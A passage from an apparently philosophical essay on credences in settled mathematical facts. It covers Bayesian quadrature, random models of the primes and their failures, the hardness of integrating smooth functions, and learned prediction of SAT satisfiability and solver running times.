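Conditionalization can handle some partial uses of the formula. The programmer can treat the symmetry as data by conditioning on the fact that $f(x)-f(-x)$ is zero for every $x$. This doesn't work for smoothness under the Wiener prior, which gives zero probability to the set of all differentiable functions. If the programmer notices that $f$ is differentiable, there is no credence left to rescale. Hennig and colleagues propose choosing a smoother prior after inspecting the source code, which replaces the prior rather than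 updating it. Hacking's rule explains why the old prior has to go, since all of its credence is on functions that the programmer has now ruled out, but not which smoother prior should take its place.

How much of the formula a reasoner may leave unused depends on which limitations count as excuses. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild proposes that a norm doesn't apply to real reasoners if no computer program could satisfy it even in principle. He proves, for example, that on a large class of spaces any computable probability measure must obey the additivity axiom for infinite sequences of events as well as for finite ones. But his standard ignores limits on time and memory. A program can compute $f(0.5)$ to any accuracy, or any digit of pi, so by this standard Savage's bettor has no excuse for being ignorant.

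Lopez-Wild contrasts his proposal with two earlier positions. Jennifer Carr argued in 2022 that theories of limited reasoners offer no principled way to decide which limitations matter, since they tend to excuse a poor memory but not delusional reasoning. David Thorstad replied in 2024 that the limits that matter are the fixed features of a reasoner's cognitive architecture, and that what is rational also depends on the resources needed to use one's abilities. Pettigrew treats these resources similarly, and uses I. J. Good's theorem on the value of information to determine when logical ignorance deserves criticism.

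By that test, a programmer who overlooks the symmetry of $f$ has done little wrong, because the 30 unnecessary evaluations take a computer almost no time. If each evaluation were a simulation that took a day, the same oversight would waste a month.

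## Why smooth functions have natural priors and discrete facts often lack them

Someone who knows that the integrand $f$ is smooth and is about 0.288 at 0.5 can make a good guess at its value at 0.6, which is about 0.270. Knowing one digit of pi doesn't help anyone guess the next. This difference is an obvious reason to doubt that the success of Bayesian quadrature has much bearing on other settled facts, although some discrete facts have excellent priors and some smooth functions have integrals that nobody knows how to compute efficiently.

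### Nearby values and neighbouring digits

Under the smooth prior that Hennig and colleagues tested, values at nearby points are strongly correlated. If the prior standard deviation is 1 everywhere and the length scale $\lambda$ is 1, one exact evaluation reduces the variance at distance $d$ to $1-e^{-2d^2}$.

| Distance from the evaluated point | Remaining standard deviation | Information gained |
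|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 2.8 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.7 bits |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.1 bits |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.0002 bits |

After a few well-spaced evaluations, every point in a short interval is therefore close to one where the function's value is known. The prior seems natural because it requires only the assumption that small changes in the input make small changes in the output, which holds for many functions in science.

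The usual credences for the digits of pi make them independent, with all ten values equally likely. Each unknown digit then has $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits of uncertainty, and learning the thousand digits before it doesn't change this. Allowing for unequal frequencies makes little difference. The first thousand decimals include 116 ones and 93 zeros. After seeing these digits, a reasoner who started with a uniform distribution over all possible sets of frequencies would have a credence of 117/1010, or 0.116, that the next digit is 1, and 0.093 that it is 0. The uncertainty would still round to 3.32 bits.

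Cryptographers design hash functions so that the hash of one file doesn't help in guessing the hash of a nearly identical file. The widely used SHA-256, for example, turns any file into 256 bits, and changing one bit of the file changes about half of them.

Yet a function can be easy to learn even if nearby values are uncorrelated. Suppose the input is a list of 20 bits, and the output is the parity of the bits in a hidden set of positions: 1 if an odd number of them are ones, and 0 otherwise. Each position has an even chance of being in the set. The list of all zeros always has output 0. Among the other lists, knowing one output leaves each of the rest at even odds, even when two lists differ in a single bit. But evaluating the 20 lists that contain a single 1 reveals the hidden set, and therefore all 1,048,576 outputs. A reasoner can therefore have a good prior for a discrete function without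 any notion of nearness.

### A random model of the primes

The best-known prior for discrete mathematical facts is one for prime numbers. Banks, Ford and Tao (2019), in *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models*, describe the model that Harald Cramér introduced in 1936. It builds a random set by including each whole number $n\ge3$ with probability $1/\log n$, independently of the others, where log is the natural logarithm. An interval of length $a$ near a large number $x$ should then contain about $a/\log x$ members, with a variance of

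$$\frac{a}{\log x}\left(1-\frac{1}{\log x}\right).$$

Zagier's *The First 50 Million Prime Numbers* gives an expected count of 8142 primes between 100,000,000 and 100,150,000. The actual count is 8154. The model's standard deviation is about 88, so the error of 12 is well within the normal range. The table shows five of Zagier's eight intervals, each of length 150,000. Only the last of the eight has a count more than one standard deviation from the expected value.

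| Start of interval | Expected primes | Actual primes | Model's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^8$ | 8142 | 8154 | 88 |
| $10^{10}$ | 6514 | 6511 | 79 |
| $10^{12}$ | 5429 | 5433 | 72 |
| $10^{13}$ | 5011 | 5065 | 70 |
| $10^{15}$ | 4343 | 4251 | 65 |

Gauss found the density $1/\log n$ at fifteen by studying tables of primes, not by applying a general principle of ignorance, and mathematicians proved it in 1896. A plausible independence argument gives the wrong density. A number near 100 million is prime if no prime up to about 10,000 divides it. If divisibility by each of these primes were independent, the chance of avoiding them all would be about 0.061, which implies more than 9,100 primes in the first interval, 12 per cent too many. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood noticed that the result of such an argument depends on where one stops checking divisors. Banks and colleagues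 quote their conclusion that "Probability is not a notion of pure mathematics, but of philosophy or physics."

Still, the density provides a starting credence that small calculations can improve. The size of 100,000,007 alone gives a credence of 0.054 that it is prime. Noticing that it is odd doubles this to 0.109. Its digits add up to 8, so 3 doesn't divide it, and the credence rises to 0.163. Its last digit is 7, so 5 doesn't divide it either, and the credence rises to 0.204. The number is prime. A computer can test a number of this size almost instantly, so the model is more useful for questions that nobody can settle by checking, such as how many primes there are below $10^{100}$.

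For such totals, the model implies with probability 1 that the number of primes up to $x$ differs from $\int_2^x dt/\log t$ by at most about $\sqrt{x}$, more exactly by $O(x^{1/2+\varepsilon})$ for every positive $\varepsilon$. Banks and colleagues note that the same claim about the actual primes is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, so the actual primes match the random model in this respect. *Small scale distribution of linear patterns of primes* (2023) notes that the hypothesis also implies that the model is accurate for every interval from $X$ to $X+X^{1/2+\varepsilon}$ when $X$ is large.

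Paul Erdős and Mark Kac proved another result of this type. The number of distinct prime factors of a large whole number $n$ approximately follows a normal distribution whose mean and variance both grow like $\log\log n$, which is about 2.9 for numbers near 100 million. Hennig and colleagues point out that the theorem is a precise statement that doesn't rely on anyone's uncertainty. But someone who can't factor a large number could reasonably use the theorem to set their credences about how many distinct prime factors it has.

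### Where the random model misleads

Cramér's model ignores divisibility by small primes. It predicts infinitely many runs of three consecutive integers that are all prime, although one of any two consecutive integers is even. It also underestimates the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. In Zagier's first interval, the model's independence assumption gives about 442 pairs. Correcting for small divisors multiplies this estimate by about 1.32, to 584. The interval actually contains 601 pairs.

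Helmut Maier found a subtler failure in 1985. Let $\pi(x)$ be the number of primes up to $x$, and consider intervals of length $(\log x)^A$. The ratio of actual to expected primes is

$$R(x)=\frac{\pi\big(x+(\log x)^A\big)-\pi(x)}{(\log x)^{A-1}}.$$

Under Cramér's model, $R(x)$ tends to 1 with probability 1 whenever $A>2$. Maier proved that for the actual primes, for every fixed $A>1$, there are constants $c<1<d$ such that $R(x)$ falls below $c$ infinitely often and exceeds $d$ infinitely often.

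For example, the pattern of numbers not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 repeats every 30 numbers and includes 8 of them. Seven consecutive numbers therefore contain about 1.87 of these on average, but the numbers from 7 to 13 contain three and those from 24 to 30 contain only one. These counts recur every 30 numbers. All primes above 5 belong to the pattern and are distributed evenly among its eight positions in the long run, so seven-number stretches that start 7 above a multiple of 30 contain more primes on average than those that start 24 above one. Maier used many more small primes and longer intervals, for which the imbalance is slight but doesn't disappear as $x$ grows.

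*Faster enumeration of primes* (2026) calls the deviations in Maier's construction extremely small, but says they should weaken confidence in the model. Atle Selberg had already shown that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, $R(x)$ is close to 1 for almost all $x$ when $A>2$. The model therefore works well for a randomly chosen interval, but it can be misleading for one chosen by its position relative to multiples of small primes.

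Andrew Granville repaired the model by discarding numbers with small prime factors and raising the probability of the rest. This raised the predicted size of the largest gap between consecutive primes up to $x$ from about $(\log x)^2$ to at least $1.12(\log x)^2$. The evidence doesn't clearly favour the repair. The largest known gap relative to $(\log x)^2$ is 1132, following the prime 1,693,182,318,746,371. For numbers of that size, Cramér's formula gives about 1230 and Granville's about 1381. Granville and Lumley (2020), in *Primes in short intervals*, write that no one has suggested a good reason for the shortfall, though they attribute part of it to formulas that are accurate only for much larger numbers. Their prediction for the largest number of primes in an interval of length about $(\log x)^2$ was also about 35 per cent too high for the numbers they could check, up to $10^{12}$.

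Consecutive primes also have an unexpected pattern in their last digits. Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so there are 16 pairs of last digits. If all were equally likely, each pair would occur about 6.25 million times among the first 100 million primes. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan (2016), in *Unexpected biases in the distribution of consecutive primes*, found 4,623,042 cases of a 1 followed by a 1, and 7,991,431 of a 9 followed by a 1. Among these primes, one ending in 1 is followed by another ending in 1 only 18.5 per cent of the time, instead of 25 per cent.

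A random model can account for part of this bias. After a prime ending in 1, numbers ending in 3, 7 and 9 come before the next number ending in 1, so one of them may be prime first. If each number near 2 billion ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 were independently prime, with a probability matching the actual density of primes, the next prime after one ending in 1 would also end in 1 about 20.5 per cent of the time. The frequency of different gaps also matters. In a later revision, *Some heuristics on the gaps between consecutive primes* (2011) explains that a gap of 6 is the most frequent in this range, which is why 7 is the most common last digit after a 1.

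Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan derive the bias from a conjecture of Hardy and Littlewood about patterns of primes. By their formula, all 16 pairs become equally common in the limit, but the bias shrinks only about as fast as $\log\log x/\log x$. Even among the primes up to $10^{100}$, pairs with a repeated last digit would be about 4 per cent rarer than one in 16. Knowing the bias barely helps to predict the last digit of a single prime, since it lowers the uncertainty from 2 bits to about 1.97. But with 100 million primes, a reasoner who assumed independence would have been almost certain that no pair's count could be so far from 6.25 million.

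### Smooth functions that are hard to integrate

A smooth function can still be hard to integrate. For example, a logical formula with 30 true-or-false variables has about a billion possible assignments. We can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into that many equal cells, one for each assignment, and define a function that has the same smooth bump in every cell whose assignment makes the formula true and is zero everywhere else. A program can evaluate this function at any point by finding the cell and checking one assignment. But the integral is the area of one bump multiplied by the number of assignments that satisfy the formula, so computing it exactly means counting them.

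If only one assignment works, a thousand evaluations in different cells have about a one in a million chance of finding it, so they will almost certainly all return zero. Bayesian quadrature with a fitted scale would then set the scale to zero and give an integral of zero with no uncertainty.

Harvey Friedman and Ker-I Ko turned this idea into a theorem in the 1980s. They call a real function polynomial-time computable if a program can find its value to $n$ binary digits in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. *Notes on space complexity of integration of computable real functions* (2014) gives their result as an equivalence between three statements:

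- For every polynomial-time computable function $f$ on $[0,1]$, the function $g(x)=\int_0^x f(t)\,dt$ is polynomial-time computable.
- The same holds for every such $f$ that is infinitely differentiable.
- FP = #P, which means that a program can count the solutions of any problem in polynomial time if it can check each proposed solution in polynomial time.

So infinite differentiability doesn't make integration easier in the worst case. Most complexity theorists think FP and #P are different, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that computing the permanent of a matrix using only additions and multiplications takes more than polynomially many steps. Lance Fortnow explains in his blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that this result doesn't settle the question for ordinary computers, which can do more than add and multiply.

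Differential equations can be harder still. Kawamura, Ota and colleagues (2013), in *Computational Complexity of Smooth Differential Equations*, study the equation

$$h(0)=0,\qquad h'(t)=g\big(t,h(t)\big),$$

where $g$ is polynomial-time computable. The value of $h$ so far affects how it changes next, so an equation can imitate the steps of a computation. In 2010 Kawamura showed that the solution can be PSPACE-hard even when $g$ is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there is a limit to how steep it can be. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The later paper extends this to smoother functions, which allow less feedback between steps. The table also includes the known results for integrals and maxima.

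| Task | Smoothness of the given function | How hard the answer can be |
|---|---|---|
| Integral | Infinitely differentiable | #P-hard |
| Maximum | Infinitely differentiable | NP-hard |
| Differential equation | Once continuously differentiable | PSPACE-hard |
| Differential equation | $k$ times continuously differentiable, for any fixed $k\ge2$ | Hard for the counting hierarchy, which allows counting problems about the answers to other counting problems |
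| Differential equation | Infinitely differentiable | No hardness result in the 2013 paper |
| All three | Analytic | Polynomial time |

An analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point, so its behaviour in one small region determines it everywhere. The bump functions aren't analytic, because an analytic function that is zero throughout a cell must be zero everywhere. The integrand in the quadrature example is analytic, so a program can compute its integral $F$ to $n$ digits in polynomial time.

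These results are less threatening to ordinary numerical work than they may seem, because they concern answers with very many digits. To handle every formula with one infinitely differentiable function, the construction must make the bumps extremely low. In Kawamura and colleagues' version for maxima, a bump of width $w$ for a problem of size $n$ is about $w^n$ high. For $n=30$ that is less than $10^{-550}$. Even in the simpler example with cells, a sample of 10,000 random assignments would estimate the fraction that satisfy the formula with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. The hard problems are finding the exact count and telling one solution from none.

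With many variables, even a rough answer can take too long to compute. A grid with ten points along each axis has $10^d$ points in $d$ dimensions. For the 19-dimensional integral in the planet example of Hennig and colleagues, evaluating all $10^{19}$ points would take about 317 years at a billion per second. Cleverer methods avoid the grid, but *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions II* (Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues, 2013) proves that for several classes of smooth functions, the number of evaluations any method needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the dimension. This includes infinitely differentiable functions if the bounds on their successive derivatives are large enough.

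### Too few values or too little computing

The curse of dimensionality comes from having too few function values. Many functions in the class agree at every point evaluated so far but have different integrals, so further reasoning about those values can't determine the correct integral.

Fu (2010), in *Multivariate Polynomial Integration and Derivative Are Polynomial Time Inapproximable Unless P=NP*, studies integrals where the reasoner knows the integrand completely. Each integrand is a product of factors, and each factor is a sum of quadratic functions of single variables. Each term of the expanded product is easy to integrate, but 20 factors with 20 terms each produce $20^{20}$, or about $10^{26}$, terms. Fu proves that no polynomial-time method can approximate all such integrals over the unit cube to within any given factor unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can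 be checked efficiently can also be solved efficiently. These integrands are polynomials, so even analytic functions can be hard to integrate when they have many variables.

A reasoner can be ignorant about a function because it has observed too few values or because it has done too little computing. Unlimited time to think, with no further observations, would remove only the second kind of ignorance. Both kinds occur with smooth functions and with discrete ones.

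| | Too few values seen | Too little computing on a complete description |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth function | A day's rainfall, estimated from readings of its rate at a few moments | The integral of Fu's polynomials |
| Discrete function | The hidden parity after 10 of the 20 evaluations | A remote digit of pi |

The charge of incoherence applies to $F$ and the digit of pi, but not to the rainfall or the hidden parity, which even an ideal reasoner would have to learn by observation. Bayesian quadrature treats $F$ as if it too had to be learned by observation, and this works well for smooth functions because $f$ has no hidden bumps between the evaluated points.

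### The best credence for an efficient reasoner

Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that someone clever enough can always find a better credence when given a complete description. A pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed into a long string of bits, and it is secure if no efficient program can tell its output from truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage.

Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the output has a million. An unlimited reasoner who knows the program and sees the first 200 bits can try all $2^{128}$ seeds. Almost certainly only one will fit, and it determines the rest of the string. An efficient reasoner can't try them all. Let $b$ be the next bit, $p$ the reasoner's credence that it is 1, and $(p-b)^2$ the penalty for inaccuracy. A constant credence of 1/2 has a penalty of 1/4. If the next bit were truly random, the expected penalty would be

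$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-b)^2\big]=\tfrac14+\mathbb{E}\big[(p-\tfrac12)^2\big]\ \ge\ \tfrac14.$$

Now suppose the reasoner's average penalty on the generator's output is $\frac14-\delta$. Anyone could then tell that output from random bits by running the reasoner on it and checking whether the penalties were too low. If the generator is secure, this test must fail, so $\delta$ must be negligible. An efficient reasoner therefore can't do noticeably better on average than assigning each bit probability 1/2, even though the description determines them all.

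This supports intermediate credences in settled facts without appealing to a prior over impossible states. But the average is over random seeds, and for one particular seed, a program with the right string built in would do perfectly. No one has proved that secure generators exist, either. A proof would imply that P and NP differ, a problem Computational Complexity describes as still far out of reach. Programmers trust their generators because many attempts to predict them have failed.

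Pi has no seed to average over, so the argument doesn't apply to it directly. The credence of 1/10 in each possible value of a remote digit lasts only until an efficient method predicts it better, as with logical inductors. For the last digit of a prime, 25 per cent for each possible digit seemed the obvious choice until someone noticed the bias in those digits.

A reasoner may be able to improve on such uninformative credences even when a problem is hard in the worst case, meaning that no efficient program solves every instance. An efficient program may still solve nearly all the instances that people meet, and a prior learned from solved instances may do well on them. Ruling this out requires average-case hardness, which means that every efficient program often fails on randomly chosen instances.

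For some problems, such as calculating the permanent of an $n\times n$ matrix modulo a prime larger than $n+1$, worst-case and average-case hardness coincide. Suppose a program gets nearly all random matrices right. To find the permanent of a particular matrix $A$, we can choose a random matrix $R$ and run the program on $A+R,\ A+2R,\ \dots,\ A+(n+1)R$. Each of these is, on its own, uniformly random, so the program probably gets them all right. The permanent of $A+kR$ is a polynomial in $k$ of degree at most $n$, so the $n+1$ answers determine it, and its value at $k=0$ is the permanent of $A$. This correlation between the permanents of apparently unrelated matrices is as useful as smoothness, but it makes the problem harder on average, because an easy method for typical matrices would give an easy method for all of them.

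### Where the line falls

A reasoner can form informative credences about both continuous and discrete facts when it knows of some structure that connects results it has the resources to compute with the result it wants. Smoothness provides this connection for functions of a few variables, as do small divisors for primes and linearity for the hidden parity. A reasoner that sees only function values has no such connection for the sparse bump functions, and an efficient reasoner has none for the output of a secure generator.

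Those who think numerical problems are special can accept all this and still point to a large practical difference. The same smoothness assumption works for integrands from astronomy, finance and engineering, and a program can sometimes verify it from the source code. When the assumption holds, theorems show how fast the error shrinks. The prior for primes took more than a century of number theory to develop, covers only primes, and was still wrong about short intervals and last digits. Someone who meets an unfamiliar discrete problem usually has no comparable prior.

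However, smoothness may look so widely useful partly because of the problems numerical analysts choose. *Parameterized Uniform Complexity in Numerics* (2012) asks which functions practitioners mean when they claim to integrate or maximize efficiently. Hardness results imply that they can't mean all polynomial-time computable functions with a given number of continuous derivatives, whatever that number is. *Representations and evaluation strategies for feasibly approximable functions* (2017) suggests part of the answer. Numerical software often represents functions by polynomials or ratios of polynomials, which favours functions that are easy to integrate. If so, the natural prior reflects a selection of convenient problems as well as a fact about smooth functions.

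Good priors are easier to find in numerical work than in most of arithmetic because smoothness is unusually easy to assume and to check. Discrete facts can also have good priors once someone finds the relevant structure, as with the primes and the hidden parity.

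## Learned predictions of satisfiability, running time and program output

For some discrete problems, researchers can get usable credences more quickly than through the long study that produced the prior for the primes. They solve many problems of one kind, then train a program on the answers to predict those of new, unsolved problems. Researchers have tried this on the satisfiability of logical formulas, the running times of solvers and the results of running computer programs, none of which has the smoothness that makes quadrature work.

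### Satisfiability and the phase transition

In the satisfiability problem, or SAT, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. Researchers usually write the formula as a set of clauses, all of which must be true. Each clause requires at least one of its literals to be true, where a literal is a variable or its negation. For example, the three clauses

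$$(x\text{ or not }y),\qquad (y\text{ or }z),\qquad (\text{not }x)$$

are all true when $x$ and $y$ are false and $z$ is true. Adding the clause (not $z$) would make the formula unsatisfiable. A formula with $n$ variables has $2^n$ possible assignments, and nobody knows an algorithm that is efficient on every formula.

In random 3-SAT, a generator builds each clause from three randomly chosen variables and negates each of them with probability 1/2. Formulas with few clauses are almost always satisfiable, and those with many almost never are. Gent and Walsh (1994), in *The SAT Phase Transition*, found a sharp change between the two in each class of random formulas they studied, with the hardest problems close to the change. For random 3-SAT it comes at about 4.26 clauses per variable. Li, Guo and Si (2023), in *G4SATBench*, choose the number of clauses $m$ by the empirical rule

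$$m=4.258\,n+58.26\,n^{-2/3},$$

which makes about half the formulas satisfiable.

Researchers first located the transition by solving large numbers of formulas. Calculating where the average number of satisfying assignments falls to 1 gives the wrong location. A given assignment makes a random clause true with probability 7/8, so a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses has $2^n(7/8)^m$ satisfying assignments on average. This falls to 1 only at about 5.19 clauses per variable. With 200 variables, the transition is at about 853 clauses, where formulas have more than 50 billion satisfying assignments on average, although about half have none. A minority of formulas have enormous numbers of solutions, which raises the average.

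Someone who knows that this generator produced an unsolved formula can therefore start with a credence of 1/2 that the formula is satisfiable. This credence is calibrated, but it is the same for every formula the generator produces.

### Predicting satisfiability from solved examples

In *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012) predicted whether formulas were satisfiable without solving them. They computed features of each formula in polynomial time, trained classifiers on solved examples and reached about 70 per cent accuracy. Accuracy did not fall as the formulas grew, even for a classifier trained only on small ones. Xu and colleagues also conjecture that a model with just two features would beat random guessing on formulas of any size.

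Earlier methods for predicting whether a propositional formula is satisfiable used features chosen by hand. *Predicting Propositional Satisfiability via End-to-End Learning* (2020) introduced neural networks that take the whole formula as input, run in linear time and predict more accurately than those methods. Reordering a formula's variables or clauses never changes whether it is satisfiable, and the networks are designed so that reordering doesn't change their prediction either.

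An earlier system, NeuroSAT, treats a formula as a graph, with a node for each literal and each clause. Edges connect each clause to its literals and each literal to its negation. In every round, each node updates a list of numbers using messages from its neighbours. After the last round, the network computes a numerical vote for each literal and converts the average into a probability that the formula is satisfiable. *GraSS* (Zhang, Ghose and colleagues, 2024) gives NeuroSAT's accuracy as 85 per cent on random formulas with 40 variables.

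Those formulas are difficult to tell apart because they come in pairs that differ in only one literal, and only one formula in each pair is satisfiable. The generator adds random clauses until the formula first becomes unsatisfiable, then negates one literal in the last clause. Every assignment that satisfies the earlier clauses makes all the literals in the last clause false, so negating any one of them makes the formula satisfiable again.

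Li and colleagues compared NeuroSAT with several other graph networks. For each kind and size of formula, they trained the networks on 80,000 pairs and tested them on another 10,000. The table gives NeuroSAT's accuracy on three of the seven kinds of formula.

| Kind of formula | 10 to 40 variables | 40 to 200 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs differing in one literal | 96.0% | 78.0% |
| Random 3-SAT at the transition | 96.3% | 84.9% |
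| Formulas with clusters of related variables, as in industrial problems | 98.8% | 99.6% |

A reasoner can't tell how confident to be from accuracy alone. Suppose half the formulas are satisfiable and a predictor is right 70 per cent of the time. The next table gives the average squared difference between its credence that a formula is satisfiable and the truth (1 if it is, 0 if it isn't).

| Accuracy | Credence in each verdict | Calibrated | Average squared error |
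|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 0.50 | Yes | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.70 | Yes | 0.21 |
| 70% | 0.99 | No | 0.29 |
| 85% | 0.85 | Yes | 0.13 |

An overconfident predictor can thus do worse than a constant credence of 1/2, even though its verdicts are better than chance. Li and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration, so their results don't settle whether NeuroSAT's probabilities are too extreme. There is some reason for optimism, because such classifiers are usually trained with a strictly proper scoring rule. The expected penalty is then lowest when the network's output equals the true frequency of satisfiability among formulas it can't tell apart. But this holds for the training distribution, and a network can also overfit its training examples.

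### Finding an assignment and proving that there is none

A satisfying assignment can be checked by going through the clauses. Showing that a formula with $n$ variables is unsatisfiable means ruling out all $2^n$ assignments, and the proof may be extremely long. Many modern solvers do this by backtracking. They set variables one at a time, and when they reach a contradiction, they find the combination of values that caused it and add a "learned clause" that rules out that combination. If no options remain, the learned clauses make up a proof that no assignment works.

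Graph networks seem instead to do something like greedy local search, in which a program keeps changing variables to reduce the number of false clauses. Li and colleagues extracted an assignment from the network after each round and counted the false clauses. In the early rounds the networks changed many variables at once, and the number of false clauses fell quickly. Later they changed very few and often settled on one assignment, sometimes with a few clauses still false. NeuroSAT behaved this way even when the researchers had trained it only to predict satisfiability.

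When a local search fails, it may simply have missed the solution. According to Zhang and colleagues, NeuroSAT found assignments for 70 per cent of the satisfiable problems in the 40-variable test. Imagine someone who answers "satisfiable" only after finding an assignment, and who has the same success rate. They would be right about 70 per cent of the satisfiable formulas and all the unsatisfiable ones. That is 85 per cent overall, the same as NeuroSAT's accuracy. After a failed search, their credence that the formula is unsatisfiable should be

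$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times0.3}\approx0.77.$$

The failed search is evidence, since it raises the credence from 0.5 to 0.77, but no number of such failures would be a proof.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the networks had learned the backtracking method. They added learned clauses to the formulas so that a backtracking solver could finish in a few steps. On random 3-SAT formulas with 40 to 200 variables, a network trained on ordinary formulas was still only about 85 per cent accurate, while one trained on formulas with learned clauses reached about 97 per cent. This suggests that networks can learn to use such clauses, but that they don't learn to do so from ordinary formulas.

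Standard graph networks can't distinguish some satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones, however long they train. Suppose six variables form a ring, and the clauses require each variable to differ from the next. Alternating true and false around the ring satisfies every clause. If the variables instead form two separate rings of three, the formula is unsatisfiable, because values can't alternate around a ring of three. Both formulas have 12 clauses, and each variable must differ from exactly two others. If all the variables in both formulas start with the same numbers, they receive the same messages in every round, so the network gives both formulas the same probability.

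Cardillo, Khyari and Straccia (2025), in *MILP-SAT-GNN*, call formulas with this kind of repetition "foldable" and prove that standard graph networks can't always distinguish the satisfiable ones from the unsatisfiable ones. One remedy is to start each node with random numbers. They prove that, for any finite set of formulas, some network with this change can classify the set to any desired accuracy. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find this network, or that the network will work on formulas outside the set.

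Much recent work therefore uses predictions to guide a conventional solver. In *Unsat Core Prediction through Polarity-Aware Representation Learning over Clause-Literal Hypergraphs*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) predict which variables belong to an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the clauses that is contradictory on its own. A solver can try those variables first. A wrong prediction may slow the solver down, but won't make its answer incorrect.

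### Larger and differently generated formulas

Xu and colleagues' classifiers kept their accuracy on larger formulas from the same generator. NeuroSAT, a graph network, can solve some problems much larger than those it trained on if it runs for more rounds. It can also find solutions to formulas that encode graph problems after training only on random formulas. But Li and colleagues found that graph networks trained to predict satisfiability did noticeably worse on larger formulas, and usually did badly on formulas from a different generator. Training on the pairs that differ in one literal improved results on other kinds of formula, perhaps because such pairs make superficial clues useless.

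Anyone can check an assignment that NeuroSAT finds, whatever the formula's source. The accuracy of a predicted probability that a formula is satisfiable depends more on the training distribution. The probability can't be checked this way, and it may be wrong on a new collection of formulas even if the network recognizes each type of formula as well as before.

Suppose a predictor is right about 85 per cent of satisfiable formulas and 85 per cent of unsatisfiable ones, and it trained on equal numbers of each. Its credence of 0.85 in a verdict of "satisfiable" is then calibrated. If only 5 per cent of the formulas in a new collection are satisfiable, the fraction of these verdicts that are true is

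$$\frac{0.05\times0.85}{0.05\times0.85+0.95\times0.15}\approx0.23.$$

A reasoner who knows the new proportion can correct for it with Bayes' rule, but the proportion is often unknown, and the features that distinguished the two types may no longer do so. For example, formulas that resemble those from real applications also have a phase transition, but at a lower ratio of clauses to variables than random 3-SAT. At the random 3-SAT ratio, someone who gave such a formula a 1/2 chance of being satisfiable would be too optimistic.

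### Predicting how long a solver will take

Researchers began predicting running times before graph networks existed, mainly to choose between solvers. The best-known system, SATzilla, uses three types of feature:

- simple counts, such as the numbers of variables and clauses
- statistics of graphs built from the formula, such as the average number of connections per node
- the results of running a solver for a short time.

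The last of these resemble the evaluations in quadrature, because the reasoner pays for a small computation to learn about a larger one.

Running time also depends on satisfiability, since a solver may stop as soon as it finds one satisfying assignment but must rule out every assignment to show that there is none. In *Hierarchical Hardness Models for SAT*, Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2007) trained separate models of running time for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, then combined them using the predicted probability of each. If, for example, the first model predicts 10 seconds, the second predicts 1,000, and the probability of satisfiability is 0.7, then averaging the logarithms with these probabilities as weights gives about 40 seconds. The credence about satisfiability thus improves the forecast of running time before anyone knows whether the formula is satisfiable.

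*GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest current test, with 107,866 formulas and eleven solvers. Stoll, Qian and colleagues predict the base-10 logarithm of the running time, as Hutter and colleagues did in an influential 2014 study. An error of 1 therefore means the prediction is wrong by a factor of ten. The table gives typical errors (root mean squared) for four solvers on formulas with at most 3,000 variables and 15,000 clauses.

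| Solver | Best model using SATzilla's features | Best graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Kissat | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| BreakIDKissat | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| KissatMABDC | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| AMSAT | 0.74 | 0.61 |

An error of 0.51 corresponds to a factor of about 3.2, and 0.64 to a factor of about 4.4. The graph networks used no hand-picked features, and Stoll and colleagues believe this is the first time any method has beaten SATzilla's features at predicting running times. The last column somewhat overstates the networks' accuracy, since it takes the best of 14 combinations of network and graph for each solver. The networks could not be trained on medium or large formulas because these were too big. With SATzilla's features, the better of two standard models had errors between 0.64 and 0.69 on the full collection.

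These models return a single number, not a distribution. If the errors were normal on the logarithmic scale, a prediction of 100 seconds with a typical error of 0.64 would imply a 90 per cent interval from about 9 to 1,130 seconds. The error figures don't show whether such intervals would contain the actual running time 90 per cent of the time. Running times near the time limit pose a particular problem because the researchers stop each run at a fixed limit and record an unfinished run as ten times that limit. Just missing the limit therefore adds a full unit to the logarithm of the recorded time.

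Some of the uncertainty about running time isn't logical, because repeated runs of the same solver on the same formula can take different times. Running time can also depend on the order of the clauses. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the clauses of 30 formulas 20 times each and ran Kissat on every version. For some formulas the running time varied greatly, although shuffling can't affect satisfiability. A predictor that ignores clause order can't predict this variation, however many examples it learns from.

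Even rough predictions can be useful for choosing a solver. SATzilla won prizes in SAT competitions in 2007, 2009 and 2012. In 2011 its designers, Xu, Hutter and colleagues, entered it as a way to evaluate the other entrants instead of competing with them. They compared SATzilla's choices with a "virtual best solver", an imaginary program that always picks the fastest solver for each formula. Researchers now measure how much of the possible improvement a selector achieves:

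$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{T_{\text{single}}-T_{\text{selector}}}{T_{\text{single}}-T_{\text{virtual best}}},$$

where each $T$ is an average running time, including the penalties for unfinished runs, and $T_{\text{single}}$ belongs to the solver that does best overall. If the three averages are 1,000 seconds for the single solver, 700 for the selector and 400 for the virtual best, the selector has closed half the gap.

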